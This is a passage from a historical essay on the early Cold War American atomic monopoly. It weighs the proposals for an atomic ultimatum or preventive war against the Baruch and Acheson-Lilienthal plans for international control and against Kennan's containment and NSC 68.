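Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Parliament, also wanted to force a settlement. In January 1948 he told the House of Commons that the best chance of avoiding war was to bring matters to a head with the Soviet government through formal, private diplomacy. In April the American ambassador in London, Lewis Douglas, reported to Washington that Churchill privately wanted to tell the Soviets to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or see their cities razed. Churchill expected them to yield. At the Conservative Party conference that October, he argued that the West was more likely to get a lasting settlement without bloodshed if it made its demands before the Russians had atomic bombs. In March 1955 he still did not think the atomic bomb had changed everything. The Spectator (1996) quotes him telling Parliament that it "did not carry us outside the scope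 of human control".

James Burnham, an American political writer and former Marxist, had a larger aim, a "World Empire" led by the United States. In *The Struggle for the World* (Burnham, 1947) he argued that once two powers had atomic bombs, the leaders of each would fear a surprise attack and conclude that they had to strike first. He thought it foolish to expect fear of retaliation to restrain them. In his view, the motive to strike first would disappear only if one authority held all the bombs. He would have preferred a voluntary world government, but he found almost no case in history of independent states uniting by choice. The Greek city-states had failed to do so even when Macedonia and then Rome threatened them all. He therefore proposed an empire that would come about through the threat of war, and quite probably through war itself.

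Burnham proposed coercing the Soviet Union without a definite ultimatum. He wanted the United States to be always ready for war and never to bluff, and he predicted that Soviet leaders would then make major concessions. But he named no agreement that would satisfy him, because he believed the danger would last until the Soviet regime fell. He hoped its own subjects would overthrow it. The intellectual biography *James Burnham* recounts that by 1950 he was arguing that a first strike could be morally obligatory if it saved lives, although he still preferred propaganda and subversion to an immediate attack.

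### Whether the "unless" matters morally

Perkins defends Russell's public position by arguing that a person who expects a threat to work is not advocating something he believes will lead to war. Perkins's *Russell and Preventive War*, part of a later exchange, bases this defense on the utilitarian distinction between whether an act is right and whether the agent deserves blame. An ultimatum might end in disaster, but its author would be less blameworthy if he had good reason to expect agreement. Perkins accepts that this excuse fails for the Marseille letter, which he considers morally equivalent to advocating war.

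Alan Ryan, one of Russell's biographers, thought that Russell's proposals always included the probability of war and that only their tone changed. Russell's 1947 speeches count against this, since he said in them that Moscow would probably agree.

The philosopher Douglas Lackey made the more serious objection that the *Cavalcade* ultimatum was hardly conditional, because it required the Soviet Union to give up its sovereignty. Perkins replies that the Soviet Union would have lost only the right to arm and make war, and could have kept its socialist system. But that right was a great deal to give up for a government that had just survived a German invasion.

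In *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, Lackey (1996) then attacked the excuse itself by imagining a killer who has resolved to murder the next girl he meets in a pink polka dot dress. The killer is no less wicked if he thinks he is unlikely to meet one. The analogy is imperfect, because the killer does not want girls to avoid polka dots, whereas Russell wanted the Soviet Union to meet his condition so that there would be no war. Blitz instead compares Russell to a police officer who threatens a suspect with a capital charge to obtain a confession. That comparison is also imperfect, because the suspect who can confess is the one who would be executed, whereas Stalin would have decided whether to accept an ultimatum and the people of Soviet cities would have died if he refused.

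Lackey makes a stronger point when he says that people who make such threats have a duty to find out how likely the threats are to work. Russell knew very little about how Soviet leaders would respond to one. In the Marseille letter he called them all, including Stalin, "fatuous and ignorant", which gave him little reason to expect a prudent concession from them.

An invented example shows how much harm a wrong estimate could do. Suppose a surprise attack would do 10 units of harm, and a war after an ultimatum would do 15 because the Red Army would have had time to prepare. If q is the chance that Moscow agrees, and agreement ends the danger, the expected harm of the ultimatum is 15(1 − q), which is less than the harm of a surprise attack only when q is above one third. Someone who puts q at 0.8 expects 3 units of harm, but if q is really 0.2, the expected harm is 12, more than the surprise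 attack that Russell refused to advocate would do.

### Making the threat believable

An ultimatum can succeed only if the other side believes it. The strategist Thomas Schelling called threats meant to make an opponent do something "compellence". Lackey uses the idea to argue that Stalin would have believed an atomic threat only if President Truman had committed himself to it publicly and irrevocably. That commitment would have bound the United States to kill enormous numbers of people if Stalin refused. Russell accepted this in the 1959 interview, saying "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

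Blitz's *Reply to Ray Perkins on Russell's Conditional Threat of War* separates the threat from the decision to fight, so that leaders could reconsider after a refusal if circumstances had changed. This would make an ultimatum safer to issue, but if Soviet leaders had known that the Americans would reconsider, they would have had more reason to refuse.

They already had grounds for doubt. A columnist in The Spectator (1947), who had heard Russell speak at a Royal Empire Society meeting, wrote that a peaceful power would have scruples about launching a preventive war. American guilt over Hiroshima was a strong deterrent to using the bomb again, and other countries knew it.

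A public commitment would have answered such doubts but made it harder for Stalin to give way. George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containment, warned in 1947 that threats could leave the Soviet government unable to yield, even if common sense favoured yielding. He advised making demands in a way that let Moscow comply without losing too much prestige. Churchill's private diplomacy would have suited this advice better than Russell's plan for an alliance that announced its terms publicly, but a private threat would also have been easier for Truman to abandon.

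Another difficulty with demanding inspection was that the weaker state had to expose itself first. Inspectors would have learned the locations of the Soviet atomic plants, which American bombers needed, while the United States still had its bombs. Soviet leaders would have had to trust an American promise not to exploit the information or return with new demands. That promise was subject to the same commitment problem that made Soviet promises unreliable. Russell had written in 1946 that appeasement "encourages continually greater demands", and Stalin could have used the same argument to reject an ultimatum.

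Churchill's demand would have been easier to accept in this respect. A withdrawal from eastern Germany would have been visible from outside and revealed no atomic secrets. But it would have left the Soviet atomic programme running, so the West would have used its threat without preserving its monopoly.

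## The case for international control by agreement

Supporters of international control wanted the United States to give up its monopoly in return for an agreement that no country would have atomic bombs of its own. Russell wanted the same agreement but was willing to demand it under threat of war. Those who preferred to negotiate argued that the monopoly would end anyway, so the United States should trade it while it could still get something in return. An American offer to disarm was worth most to the Soviet Union before it had bombs. Stopping other countries from starting production would also be easier than accounting for what they had already made. By 1950, State Department papers listed Soviet bombs and the large stocks of fissile material, at least in the United States, as serious problems for any control scheme.

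### Bohr and Stimson

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, made the case for international control before anyone had an atomic bomb. He met Churchill in May 1944 and President Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiations, but neither did. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which draws lessons from this history for governing new technologies such as AI, summarises a memorandum that Bohr wrote for Roosevelt in July 1944. In it, Bohr warned of an arms race after the war and called for a full exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some "guarantee of common security". He did not explain how anyone would verify an agreement or what would happen to existing plants and bombs.

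Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, took up the idea five weeks after Hiroshima. At the Potsdam conference in July, he and Truman had discussed whether it was safe to share the bomb with a police state. By 11 September, Stimson (1945) had concluded in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that the United States could not use the bomb to force political change inside Russia, and that demanding such change would only cause resentment.

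Stimson compared two risks. If the United States approached Moscow at once, the Russians might abuse its trust and start producing bombs a little sooner. If it went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", they would become more suspicious, work harder on their own bomb and be less likely ever to accept a lasting agreement. He thought the second risk was greater, writing that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". He cared less about whether the Russians needed four years or twenty to build a bomb than about whether they would be willing partners when they succeeded.

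He proposed that the United States stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three governments promised never to use a bomb without the consent of the other two. He wanted Washington to consult the British and then go directly to Moscow, because he doubted that Soviet leaders would take a proposal from a large group of nations seriously. France, China and the United Nations could come in later.

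Stimson's plan had no inspectors. The United States would have stopped its publicly known work on the bomb in return for a Soviet promise to stop any work that the Americans could not see. He accepted this risk because he believed that Soviet intentions depended partly on how the Americans behaved. But in August Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

The government chose a slower route through the United Nations. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush proposed starting with an exchange of basic science, then adding inspection, and finally converting American bombs to peaceful uses. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had hoped the bomb would help him negotiate with the Russians. When it did not, he adopted a version of Bush's plan and took it to Moscow in December. The Soviet government agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, which the General Assembly created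 in January 1946.

In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and General Groves also tentatively suggested that, in the meantime, the United States keep producing fissile material but store it as metal bars instead of assembling it into bombs. Inspectors could check the bars once an inspection system existed. The United States would lose only the ability to use the material without a period of preparation. Two months later, Groves wrote his memorandum about destroying untrusted countries' capacity to make atomic weapons.

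### How the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme would have worked

In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to study safeguards. The committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority. Oppenheimer was the only physicist, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. In March *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their scheme, soon called the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

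The consultants began by trying to design an inspection system, but they unanimously concluded that inspection alone would fail. Much atomic work is the same whether its purpose is peaceful or military, since a reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium. Inspectors would therefore have to work out what a plant's owners intended to do with its output. By one estimate, a single gaseous diffusion enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors to check individual people as well as accounts and instruments. Good scientists would not want such a job, and inspectors who did no research of their own might not recognise a new process. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

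The consultants wanted an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own and run the dangerous parts of the industry itself. They called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve one of the main problems of making a bomb, which were getting the raw material, producing enough fissile material and turning it into a weapon. They divided the field as follows:

- Dangerous, and reserved for the Authority: mining and refining uranium (and, to a lesser extent, thorium), enriching uranium, making and separating plutonium, and research on atomic explosives.
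- Safe, and open to countries and companies under licence: using radioactive materials in medicine and research, running small research reactors, and producing power in reactors whose fuel was unsuitable for bombs.

Ownership would make cheating easier to recognise. If only the Authority could mine uranium, then any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owners said it was for. The Authority's geologists and engineers would do much of the inspecting during their ordinary work, and their own research would keep them up to date. They could concentrate on raw materials, because nobody could make a bomb without uranium, and rich deposits were known in relatively few places.

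Part of the scheme depended on a technical mistake. The consultants believed that the Authority could "denature" uranium-235 and plutonium, leaving them usable as reactor fuel but useless for bombs without a large effort to purify them. Zaidi and Dafoe write that this is not technically possible, although experts at the time thought it was. Without denaturing, power reactors would have been much more dangerous, and the Authority would have had to own or closely supervise far more of the industry.

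The Authority might also have missed a secret plant. In August 1946 Groves told American negotiators that it would not be difficult to hide any of the Oak Ridge processes in one of the larger American industrial plants. But the consultants argued that a whole programme, from mine to bomb, would be too big to conceal, even if some of its parts could be hidden.

A government could also seize the Authority's plants on its own territory, where only a token guard would protect them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recommended spreading plants and stockpiles among the major countries, so that if one country seized its share, the others would have similar facilities. The consultants estimated that the country would then need "a year or more" to produce enough bombs to affect a war, which would give the others time to respond.

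The United States would thus have given up a lead of several years for about a year's warning, and helped to put plants producing bomb-grade material in other countries, probably including the Soviet Union. The consultants thought this was worth it because the lead was temporary and, in an uncontrolled arms race, an atomic attack might come with no warning.

American knowledge would have passed to others in four stages:

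1. During the negotiations, the United States would explain enough theory for other governments to judge the plan. Acheson's committee estimated that this could save as much as a year for a country otherwise able to build bombs within five.
2. When the Authority came into existence, it would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge.
3. When it was ready to run production plants, it would receive the industrial know-how.
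4. When it took over research on explosives, it would learn how to build a bomb.

Physical control would follow a similar order, from mines to production plants to explosives. If the scheme broke down partway, the United States would still have plants on its own soil and be well placed to make bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* left open when the United States should stop making bombs. It treated the timetable as a matter for negotiation, which might determine whether other countries accepted the scheme but not whether it would work. When negotiations began, the American and Soviet governments disagreed about the order of the steps, and this was one of their main disputes.

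### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the American proposal. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing a plant. The Soviet Union and the other four great powers could normally veto action in the Security Council, but no country would be able to veto that punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Baruch also gave the Authority less to own, shifting responsibility for mining and refining to private industry, according to Zaidi and Dafoe.

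Baruch's position on the veto annoyed some on his own side. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all thought the veto hardly mattered. Wallace argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war. On this view, Baruch was demanding a concession that had little practical use and that the Soviet Union was very unlikely to make.

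Wallace also objected to the order of the steps. He wrote that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch's plan would make it show both, after which the United States could decide whether to continue the game. But the objection also applied to the consultants' scheme, which made control of raw materials the Authority's first job.

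Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention to ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons and destroy all existing stocks within three months (Australian Delegation, United Nations, 1946). One committee would consider the exchange of scientific information, including industrial methods, and another would work on policing and sanctions. According to the newspaper report *SOVIET'S PROPOSAL*, Gromyko asked why countries should go on stockpiling atomic weapons if they all agreed that atomic energy should serve only peaceful purposes. *ATOMIC ENERGY*, another newspaper report, says he told a private meeting in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

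| Step | Baruch's order | Gromyko's order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States explains the theory behind its plan. It risks helping a rival build a bomb sooner. | All countries promise not to make, keep or use atomic bombs. The United States risks secret Soviet work, because nobody is checking. |
| 2 | The Authority surveys and takes control of uranium and thorium. The Soviet Union risks revealing targets while the United States still has bombs. | Countries destroy their bombs within three months. The whole risk falls on the United States, the only country that has any. |
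| 3 | The Authority takes over production plants and builds others abroad. The United States loses much of its lead, while the Soviet Union gives up its own programme and still faces American bombs. | A committee arranges the exchange of information. The United States has the most to reveal. |
| 4 | Once control is working, the United States gives up its bombs. It risks a hidden bomb elsewhere, and the Soviet Union risks that the Americans will never be satisfied. | Another committee works out inspection and sanctions. The United States risks a Soviet veto. |

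Gromyko set no deadline for the committees, so their work could have overlapped with the ban, but the United States would probably have destroyed its bombs before any inspector started work. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have been at a disadvantage for much longer. Groves thought the stages would take at least five years even if they overlapped. Counted from Baruch's speech, that meant June 1951 at the earliest, nearly two years after the Soviet Union tested a bomb. Baruch was therefore asking Stalin to abandon a programme that would succeed in about three years and to wait at least five for the United States to disarm.

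### What the two governments wanted

The clearest evidence of American thinking comes from a meeting between Baruch's team and senior officers on 22 August 1946. According to the US Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946), John Hancock of Baruch's team said they had "no intention whatever" of compromising on the plan's basic principles. Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had not definitely promised to destroy its bombs, although the public seemed to think it had. Groves wanted the world to see that the Russians had been given every chance to accept, so that other countries and American scientists would support whatever the United States did if the Russians refused.

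Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating only for propaganda. Groves's remark supports this, but the rest of the discussion suggests that some participants still took the plan seriously. They argued about how to punish a violator if nobody had any bombs, and whether the United Nations should keep some for that purpose. Ferdinand Eberstadt, another member of Baruch's team, suggested that the United States first hold its bombs in trust, then transfer them to a United Nations force, and finally see them destroyed. This would have made American disarmament more gradual, though the Soviet Union would still have faced American bombs in the first stage.

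*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, discusses cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that show the Soviet side. On 7 November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting international control. He suggested adding permanent control through "special inspection bodies" within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed two days later, asking only that inspection of atomic energy be separate from inspection of other arms reductions.

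The cables show that Soviet leaders were willing to change their public position, but not that they would have let inspectors into their atomic plants. Molotov was responding to criticism, and a Soviet scientific adviser had already warned him that appearing to oppose all verification weakened the Soviet position. Because the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, Moscow might also have been able to use its veto to restrict them. Holloway thinks Stalin wanted to keep the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, so criticising Baruch's plan and offering a coherent alternative made sense whether or not Stalin wanted an agreement.

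By December the American plan had a large majority in the United Nations commission. A press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* lists the terms then under discussion. They still ruled out a veto to protect violators and would have let the commission decide when each stage was complete. On 30 December the commission approved its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place this vote in the Security Council. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Council, so the plan went no further. The vote also gave Moscow a reason to keep its veto, since it could expect to lose most votes without one.

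The commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress. The talks stopped in November 1949, two months after Truman announced the Soviet test.

### Why the negotiations failed

Baruch's terms made agreement harder, but the original Acheson-Lilienthal plan probably would not have succeeded either. It too would have sent geologists into the Soviet Union while the United States still had bombs, and it set no date for American disarmament. Dropping Baruch's demand on the veto would have removed one dispute but left both of these problems. Wu faults American policymakers, beginning before Baruch, for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required.

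Soviet resistance to inspection was a more serious obstacle, and it had reasons beyond Stalin's secrecy. As under Russell's ultimatum, inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would have found targets for American bombers. If the Soviet Union had let in too few inspectors to expose its plants, the Americans could not have been sure that it was keeping its promises. Soviet leaders also expected the Authority to be under American influence. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, the adviser who had warned Molotov about verification, thought that any controlling organisation would in reality probably be American.

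Stalin may have been determined to have a bomb whatever the Americans offered. He had started the crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke, and he opposed admitting foreign inspectors. Gromyko, who had conducted the negotiations, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. This is a late recollection, but it fits what Stalin did. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If Stalin believed this, his determination was partly a response to American policy, as Stimson had feared.

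The Americans had their own reason to keep the bomb. The army had discharged nearly 7 million people by April 1946, and many officials were counting on the bomb to make up for their loss. Even a perfectly enforced agreement would have left Western Europe facing a larger Soviet army without the bomb's protection. Groves did not think the United States could give up the bomb until there was an enforceable ban on war itself, which he considered unlikely.

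Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have prevented it. This explains 1946 more convincingly than blaming Baruch or Stalin alone. A more flexible American negotiator would still have faced Stalin, and even a more cooperative Soviet leader would have had to reveal his plants to a country that could bomb them. Zaidi and Dafoe think that success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military strength or a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status. They also cite one historian who speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

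The evidence is weaker for Bohr's and Stimson's proposals, because nobody put them to the Soviet Union. By the time Stimson wrote his memorandum, an agreement would have had to stop a Soviet crash programme already under way. Bohr wanted to begin talks a year earlier, before Hiroshima had shown Stalin what the bomb could do. But the United States had no bombs to give up then, and Bohr had not worked out how to verify a promise not to build them.

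## The case for keeping the lead and waiting

While the talks on international control were failing, the American government was already following a different policy. It kept its bombs, paid for Western Europe's recovery, promised to resist an attack and waited for Soviet power to weaken. In a broadcast of 1 September 1950, which the Truman Library (1950) reproduces, President Truman listed the main steps:

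- 1947: military and economic aid to Greece and Turkey, to help their governments withstand communist pressure.
- 1948: the Marshall Plan, a programme of American aid to rebuild the economies of Western Europe.
- 1948 to 1949: the Berlin airlift, which supplied the western sectors of the city by air during the Soviet blockade.
- 1949: the North Atlantic Treaty, a defensive alliance of the United States, Canada and ten European countries.

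None of these steps required a war or Stalin's consent. Advocates of striking first wanted to act before the American lead ran out, but supporters of containment thought the United States could safely lose its monopoly, because the Soviet Union's other weaknesses would undermine it if the West stood firm.

### Kennan's patient opponent

The best-known argument for waiting came from George Kennan, then head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, who published *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (1947) under the pseudonym "X". Kennan started from Marxist theory. In his account, Soviet leaders believed that capitalism would inevitably fall, so they were in no hurry to bring it down. Lenin had also taught them not to risk what the revolution had already won. Because they had no timetable, they could retreat from a stronger opponent without panic. Kennan thought this made them more responsive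 to force than Hitler or Napoleon, though harder to discourage with a single defeat.

Kennan proposed meeting Soviet pressure with "counter-force" wherever it appeared, and asked what would happen inside the Soviet Union if the West did this for ten to fifteen years. The war had exhausted the population. Heavy industry had grown at the expense of farming, housing and transport. Nobody knew how the Communist Party would replace Stalin, and its only previous change of leader had taken 12 years to settle, with millions of people dying as a result. Kennan expected the strain to end in "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power".

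If Kennan was right, a later war was much less likely than advocates of striking first assumed, because Soviet leaders did not need one and could always put it off. Wright's *Mr. "X" and Containment* describes him turning in 1946 and 1947 against Americans who thought war must follow if cooperation failed. But Kennan admitted that nobody could prove or disprove his belief that Soviet power was already decaying.

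Kennan's article does not mention the atomic bomb, but Wright finds that Kennan's confidence had rested since the war on American military superiority, which he expected to make Stalin hesitate to fight. Ten years from July 1947 would run well past mid-1953, American intelligence's most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Kennan's policy therefore depended on Soviet leaders remaining cautious after they had atomic weapons.

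Walter Lippmann made a different objection in his newspaper columns that autumn. He predicted that containment would commit American forces indefinitely to holding actions around the edges of the Soviet sphere, while Moscow kept the initiative. His objection is a good reason to choose carefully which places to defend, but not a reason to start a war.

### What the intelligence agencies expected

In March 1948, the month after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia, General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, cabled that war might come "with dramatic suddenness". According to Steury's *Origins of CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Union*, Clay apparently meant only to urge caution, but his cable alarmed Washington. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the State Department and the three armed services formed a joint committee to judge the danger, and Steury reprints its conclusions.

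| Date | Judgement | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March 1948 | The Soviet Union would not take direct military action in 1948 | It might do so if it thought the United States was planning to attack |
| July 1948 | The gains from conquering Western Europe and the Near East were unlikely to tempt Soviet leaders before 1950 | They had the forces to do it quickly, and air force intelligence dissented |
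| 27 August 1948 | A deliberate attack in 1948 or 1949 was still not probable | The possibility had increased slightly, and the evidence was too meagre for a firm conclusion |
| 21 April 1949 | A deliberate attack in 1949 was improbable | The danger of war through miscalculation had increased |

The committee had very little information about Soviet intentions and relied heavily on what it called "the logic of the situation". Naval intelligence complained in August that any conclusion was of doubtful value to planners if the evidence could not support one either way.

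The logic was still reasonable. In July the committee estimated that it would take two or three years for the Soviet Union to benefit significantly from conquering Western Europe, even if it obtained a quick peace. If the war went on, it would not have the resources to defend what it had taken.

In April 1949 the committee considered whether Soviet leaders might want a preventive war of their own. The Soviet Union had far more troops ready in Europe and Asia than the West did, but Western Europe was recovering and organising its defence, so this lead too might shrink. The committee also listed reasons for Soviet leaders to avoid war. They would certainly have to fight the United States at once, their defences against atomic attack were poor, they had no means to strike America decisively, and American industry was strong. It added that they could reasonably hope to improve their position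 with time. If they were waiting for that reason, their patience was weak evidence that they would stay peaceful once they were stronger.

The committee thought Soviet leaders were unlikely to attack unless they believed the West was preparing an attack that they could not prevent by other means. An ultimatum would have given them grounds for that belief.

These estimates covered no more than the next two years, whereas advocates of striking first feared a war at any time after the Soviet Union had bombs. A war can be improbable in any one year and still fairly likely over a long period. If the chance is 3 percent a year, the chance over 15 years is 1 − 0.97¹⁵, or about 37 percent. Under the invented figures used earlier, that is above the 20 percent threshold for a strike that succeeded half the time and left the danger unchanged when it failed, so such a strike would be justified. A strike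 that doubled the danger when it failed would not be, because its threshold was 60 percent.

Kennan expected the yearly risk to fall as Soviet power mellowed. If it started at 3 percent and fell by a fifth each year, the total risk over 15 years would be only about 14 percent. A strike would then need nearly a three-in-four chance of success, even if failure left the danger unchanged. The case for waiting depended on whether the danger would shrink with time, which the annual estimates could not show.

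### Why NSC 68 rejected war

In January 1950 Truman ordered a review of American aims and plans in light of the Soviet bomb. Paul Nitze, who had taken over the planning staff from Kennan, led the drafting of the resulting paper, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. It went to Truman in April, seven months after the monopoly had ended.

Nitze's team compared four courses: continuing as before, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, going to war, and building up Western strength much faster. They began their discussion of war with the advocates' arguments. The Soviet Union was in effect already at war with the free world and was holding back its armies only because that suited it. Some advocates added that free countries would probably never mobilise properly without a war. The drafters called this "a powerful argument in the light of history", but they rejected war on four grounds:

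- Military doubt: the United States could attack effectively only with atomic bombs, and these alone would not make Soviet leaders surrender. Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Eurasia, and Western Europe would suffer terribly in the long war that followed.
- Moral repugnance: many Americans would be repelled by a surprise attack. They would probably support the war once it began, but their sense of responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive".
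- Opinion at home and abroad: many Americans would doubt that the war was just and that their government had tried every reasonable way to keep the peace. Such doubts would be more common abroad, particularly in Western Europe after a Soviet occupation, because the occupiers would have killed their most articulate opponents.
- The aftermath of victory: these doubts would make it hard to create a satisfactory international order. Winning the war would also bring the United States little closer to winning the ideological conflict.

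The drafters made an exception for a Soviet attack that was on its way or imminent, in which case they wanted American forces to strike first if possible. This is pre-emption, which is narrower than the Crossroads board's proposal, which might have allowed an attack on a country that was only stockpiling fissile material.

None of the four grounds depends on the Soviet Union having atomic bombs, so all of them would have applied during the monopoly. The military doubt would have been stronger in 1948, when the United States had fewer bombs and Soviet forces could already overrun Western Europe. A larger stockpile might have reduced that doubt, but it would have done little to weaken the other three grounds.

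*NSC 68* says much less about an ultimatum. It notes as one of the "present realities" that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to obtain agreements, but does not explain why.

They also wanted to make the case for a military build-up. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, quotes him explaining in 1953 that the team had wanted security spending of about $50 billion a year. They left the figure out because other officials would not have agreed to a paper that included it. Rejecting war helped clear the way for the build-up, so they had little incentive to look for a stronger case for war. Even so, their military objection was serious, and the advocates of war needed to answer it.

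### A longer lead than the country had

Supporters of containment accepted that the monopoly would end, but many officials expected more time to prepare. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes a National Security Council paper of November 1948 which forecast that Soviet atomic, biological and chemical capabilities would match the West's by 1955. The Council thought Moscow was not seeking a war, and warned against expanding the federal budget too far.

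Truman kept military spending low. In 1948 the armed services asked for $29 billion for the next budget, nearly twice his ceiling of $15 billion. They then calculated that just maintaining their existing capabilities would cost $23.6 billion. In January 1949 Truman asked Congress for $14.24 billion. Battle writes that the president feared the appearance of rearmament would provoke the Soviet Union into war. His caution fit the intelligence committee's warnings, but it left the West with few forces besides its atomic bombers to deter an attack when the monopoly ended.

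The National Security Council paper *NSC 68* conceded that the Soviet threat was "more immediate than had previously been estimated". It warned that by 1954 the Soviet Union could deliver a devastating surprise attack. It called for more bombs, larger conventional forces and better air and civil defences, so that the United States could survive a first blow and retaliate. This buildup, it argued, might delay the time when Soviet leaders could calculate that a surprise attack would be "advantageous", and so give the Soviet system longer to change.

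This gave Nitze's team a later main deadline than advocates of preventive war, who wanted to act before the Soviet Union got its first bombs. The team was more concerned with the date when the Soviet Union could cripple American retaliation, which the United States could keep postponing if it was willing to pay. Truman did not approve the paper until September 1950, after the Korean War had begun. According to Teaching American History's *NSC 68*, military spending then rose from a request of less than $13 billion that spring to more than $60 billion in 1951.

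### The objection that waiting was also a choice

People who wanted action argued that waiting meant choosing to face Stalin after he had atomic bombs. Churchill said in 1948 that the West should make its demands before then. The CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb*, published within the government in 1950, shows that the worry was reasonable. Its analysts tentatively forecast 100 Soviet bombs during 1953 and 200 between mid-1954 and the end of 1955. They thought about 200 bombs delivered on the right targets might knock the United States out of a war.

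The analysts saw no firm basis for assuming that Moscow intended to start a war with a potentially stronger United States. Before launching an atomic attack, Soviet leaders would probably need to be almost certain that they could achieve surprise and prevent effective retaliation. They would also need a better bomber than the Tu-4, their copy of the American B-29. The regime was especially vulnerable, because a few bombs on Moscow might destroy the centre that controlled everything else. On this view, Stalin would still have strong reasons not to use atomic bombs once he had them, provided that American bombers could survive a first strike.

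The intelligence branches of the State Department, army, navy and air force all dissented from the CIA's estimate, on various grounds. The estimate also raised a problem for Kennan, who hoped that years of frustration would make Soviet leaders more moderate. The CIA analysts warned that if those leaders gained military superiority and then lost faith in the collapse of capitalism, they might find the temptation to attack irresistible. Containment was meant to destroy that faith, so it would be safe only if the West also stayed ahead militarily. This supports Nitze's build-up better than Truman's earlier budgets.

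Truman rejected preventive war on moral grounds. In his September 1950 broadcast, a week after Navy Secretary Matthews publicly suggested starting a war for peace, he called preventive war "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States". The Truman Library Institute's *Truman's Farewell Address* (2017) reproduces his January 1953 answer to people who had written to ask why the country did not issue an ultimatum or drop the bomb and "get it over with". He told them that Americans were "not made that way" and that "starting a war is no way to make peace".

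### How much of the restraint was a decision

*Containing the Atom* (Pauly 2010) describes how Truman reserved the decision to use the bomb for the president and supported the 1946 law that gave custody of atomic weapons to a civilian commission. Forrestal repeatedly asked for military custody instead. Pauly treats Truman's choices as the beginning of a tradition of not using nuclear weapons. But they are better evidence that Truman wanted to make the decision himself than that he had already ruled out a first strike, since a president with sole authority could also have ordered one.

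American military weakness also weighed against preventive action. By 1947 the command responsible for atomic bombing was at half strength and had only 22 aircraft able to carry the weapons, according to Battle. Some of this weakness came from policy. Truman set the budget ceilings, and civilian custody kept the bombs away from the crews who would have dropped them. But the public wanted the army home, and no president could easily have kept a wartime force together in 1946.

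In the first year or two, habit probably explains American inaction better than any decision about preventive war. Schnabel writes that few Americans realised the Cold War had begun until it was well under way, and that their leaders were slow to react. Most of them did not yet see the Soviet Union as an enemy, so they were not choosing to hold back from a war with it.

The Berlin blockade is better evidence that Truman chose restraint. The United States had a serious quarrel with Moscow while it still held the monopoly, and Truman responded with an airlift and continued to hold down military spending. He was still rejecting preventive war in 1953, when the armed forces were much stronger, so weakness cannot fully explain his restraint. But by then the Soviet Union could retaliate with atomic bombs, and nobody can know what he would have done in 1948 with the forces he had in 1953.

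## How long the monopoly was expected to last

Anyone deciding whether to use the American lead or wait had to estimate when the Soviet Union would have its first bomb. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Gordin found forecasts ranging from two years to never. According to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, President Truman thought the Soviet Union would "never" match the American achievement, and when he heard about the 1949 Soviet test he wondered how "those Asiatics" had managed it.

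The official forecasts came mainly from the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which did the analysis for the CIA and its short-lived predecessor. Steury gives their dates, and Gordin quotes most of the other forecasts in the table. The forecast by a Denver conference of scientists comes from a news item clipped together with Leviero's *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Year implied |
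|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | General Groves, to the War Department | Seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952 to 1955 |
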